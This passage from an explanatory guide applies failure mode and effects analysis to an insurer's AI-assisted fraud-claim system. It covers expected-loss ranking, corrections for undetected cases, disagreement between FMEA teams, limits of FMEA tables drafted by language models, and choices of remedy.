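Expected loss ranks the failures in the same order as the RPN, but the gaps between them are very different. The invented invoice has three times the RPN of the reversed ranking and 56 times its expected loss. The insurer can also compare expected loss with the price of a repair, which it can't do with an RPN.

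Expected loss and Action Priority give opposite results for the reversed ranking. The test before each release removes nine-tenths of the failure's expected loss, but Action Priority gives detection so little weight that the failure would be rated High with any detection score from 2 to 10. Both results are useful, because the £45 expected loss is based on a guess about something that has never happened, and it averages many months without a loss with a rare one that costs £180,000. A sensible compromise is to rank by expected loss and separately review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

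Expected loss can also include how long an error goes unnoticed and how many patients it affects. Rangel and colleagues point out that the severity, occurrence and detection scores cover neither. If the insurer took three months to notice a reversed ranking, the cost of each case would triple, but a team could easily leave all three scores unchanged.

### Correcting for cases that nobody found

Teams usually estimate occurrence from the cases they know about, which makes a silent failure look rare. The insurer knows of eight fraudulent claims it paid because the system read only the first invoice. It found them by accident, so there are probably more.

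If the insurer discovers only some of the cases, the correction is

true number of cases = cases found / share of cases found

With an assumed detection rate of 10%, the eight known cases become 80 a year.

| Share of cases found | Cases per year | Occurrence score | RPN | Action Priority | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 3 | 150 | Low | £633 |
| 50% | 16 | 3 | 150 | Low | £1,267 |
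| 10% | 80 | 4 | 200 | Medium | £6,333 |
| 5% | 160 | 5 | 250 | Medium | £12,667 |

At 10%, this failure has by far the largest expected loss of the four. Its RPN rises by only a third, leaving it in second place, because a tenfold increase in cases adds just one point to the occurrence score.

Under Action Priority, every failure with an occurrence score of 1 is rated Low, even if severity and detection are both 10. A team that gave a 1 to anything it had never seen would therefore give low priority to the failures that are hardest to detect. On the scale that Kornek and Bert's hospital uses, a 1 means the causes of the failure are not possible, and establishing that takes more evidence than an empty incident log.

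The insurer can replace the assumed 10% with a measurement. If a tenth of claims contain more than one invoice, 80 cases a year would be about one in 150 of those claims. Checking 300 of them would probably find one or two cases, though it would take both investigators most of a month. Planting known frauds of this type would be quicker, but they may be easier to find than real ones.

### Whether another team would get the same ranking

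In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team carried out its own FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. Westgard summarises the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012).

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
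| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The two teams did not agree on the five most important failures. The average RPN was roughly 23 for the first team and 90 for the second, so a cut-off of 100 would have given them very different amounts of work. Some of the differences may be real, since the teams worked in different hospitals. Two teams are also too few to show how much disagreement is typical.

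The small overlap also suggests that both lists were far from complete. Two lists of 50 with 17 in common contain about 83 different failures. If the teams found failures independently, the same calculation used to estimate how many errors two reviewers missed gives about 147 failures in total (50 × 50 / 17), so the two teams together found slightly more than half.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' work with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Of the nine they had not foreseen, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. An omitted dose is underuse, and the teams would have identified it immediately by applying the guide word "no" to "give the antibiotic".

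The teams' scores did not match the incident reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought they would recur about once a year. They also gave much higher severity scores. This comparison is weaker than the one about omitted doses, because staff don't report every incident, and few reports can mean poor detection.

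When the Ontario physicists' scores for a failure varied widely, they discussed it and could then revise their scores. They came closer on severity and occurrence, but still disagreed about detection. Some of that disagreement is legitimate because their equipment and procedures differ. But detection is the score that matters most for outputs that look right, so the insurer should measure it instead of having people agree on it in a meeting.

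### FMEAs drafted by language models

A language model can draft a failure table in minutes. *From Documents to Database* (2025) uses language models to draft tables for industrial equipment from technical documents, with plans to also draw on existing FMEA databases. In *Chat-of-Thought* (2025), several language-model agents play different experts and write the analysis together without human help. If the agents all use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the analysis is right, because they may miss the same failures.

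*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) gives a more direct warning, although it tested other engineering documents instead of FMEAs. The researchers compared human experts' documents with those from three language models, each given three kinds of prompt. The models' documents could closely resemble the experts' on an automatic measure of textual similarity. But when the researchers read the best set themselves, they found requirements that the models had fixed too early, estimates with no basis, and unnecessary detail.

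Estimates with no basis are a serious fault in a failure table. A model may write "occurrence: 3" with no data behind it, and that 3 will look the same as one somebody calculated from 120,000 claims, so the table itself would contain wrong outputs that look right. Today's models may do better than those of early 2025, but even a stronger model can't determine how many fraudulent claims the insurer has paid without the records.

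Models are more useful for listing failures than for scoring them. In the STPA experiment by Tetteh and colleagues, strong models recovered all the researchers' rules. The insurer could run a harder test by giving a model the statement of intended function, without incident records, and counting how many past failures appear in its table. Human teams foresaw 59% of incidents in a similar test by Shebl and colleagues. People should write their own list before seeing the model's, because reading it first could narrow what they look for.

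### Whether the discussion is worth having anyway

Defenders of FMEA often say that the discussion is valuable even if the scores are unreliable. Shebl and colleagues partly agree, and consider FMEA useful for helping people from different professions understand a process. When a researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, the main steps she recorded matched those that both teams had mapped.

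But neither team identified omitted doses through the discussion. The discussion also depends on who takes part. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of eight processes in a children's hospital department, participants contributed little to the analysis and conclusions.

Scoring can also take time away from discussion. For *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed 21 people who led work on medicines in British hospitals. According to Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, one felt the team had wasted a lot of time because "you can get caught up on just the score". Another said scores changed dramatically if the team's members changed halfway through.

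An FMEA in healthcare takes about 96 hours of staff time, according to figures quoted by Westgard: eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half. In the same time, the insurer's investigators could check 96 held claims against the documents. At a rate of 28 false files per 670 holds, they would find about four. These checks would give the insurer real examples and a rough failure rate, but they would not reveal a reversed ranking that hasn't happened yet or a fraudulent claim that the system has already paid.

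The defence therefore justifies listing failures, but not arguing at length over whether a score is 6 or 7. The insurer would do better to have two small groups list failures separately, combine the lists, compare them with past complaints, and use the time saved to measure the failures that look most expensive.

### Choosing what to do

If a failure comes from a known fault in the code, the insurer should normally correct the fault. A programmer can fix the date rule and make the system read every invoice. But no single line of code makes a language model invent evidence, and other faults may take months to repair. In those cases the insurer has five choices.

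| Choice | At the insurer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | The system lists suspicious pages but no longer writes reasons | Investigators have to find the contradictions themselves |
| Limit its scope | A clerk handles every claim with an American bill | Extra work on about 50 claims a month |
| Add a check | A program blocks a file if the cited page lacks the stated date and amount | Real evidence that the system has misunderstood |
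| Make the action reversible | A hold ends after ten days unless an investigator has confirmed the evidence | Some fraud gets paid when investigators fall behind |
| Accept and monitor | The insurer keeps the release test for reversed rankings and tracks the share of fraud among held claims | A reversal that affects only a small group of customers |

The expected losses help show which fixes are worth paying for. The American date error costs £200 a month, so sending 50 claims a month to a clerk is worthwhile only if each takes less than £4 of the clerk's time. Using a clerk might do for a few weeks until the programmer corrects the rule. If the citation check caught three-quarters of the false files that now get through, it would save £1,890 a month, which would probably cover its cost.

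Prevention is usually better than an extra check. Improved detection is the last option on the reference card for engineers, and Rangel and colleagues favour preventing errors over catching them. Severity is harder to reduce, since a better check doesn't make a missed failure less severe. According to Barsalou, reducing severity requires changing the basic design.

Making an action reversible is one such change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents into four tiers of risk and reserves the highest for irreversible harm. The same distinction applies to individual actions. The insurer can lift a hold but will rarely recover money from a fraudster, so it should check large payments beforehand, but checking a hold within a few days may be enough.

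Each remedy can bring new failures, so it needs its own row in the table. For example, the citation check might block accurate files because it can't read handwriting. Planning a repair doesn't reduce the risk. AIAG and VDA's *AIAG FMEA HB 2019 Errata* (2020) specifies that if a team takes no action, the risk and the Action Priority stay the same. The insurer should lower the detection score for invented invoices only after the new check has caught some planted as a test.

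### What a reviewer should ask to see

A finished table can look thorough even if nobody has tested anything in it. Before accepting the insurer's analysis, a reviewer should ask for:

- the statement of intended function, including the kinds of claim it covers
- the separate lists and scores that people wrote before they discussed them
- the number of known cases behind each occurrence estimate, and the detection rate used to correct it
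- a comparison with past complaints and incidents, including those that the team had failed to foresee
- an owner, a deadline and a test result for each repair, in line with VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023), which requires teams to confirm that their actions worked
- a written reason for each serious failure that the insurer has chosen to accept, with the measurement it will watch and the level at which it will reconsider

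The reviewer should also pick one low-ranked failure and ask how the insurer would know if it were happening now. If the only answer is that nobody has reported it, no evidence supports the occurrence score.
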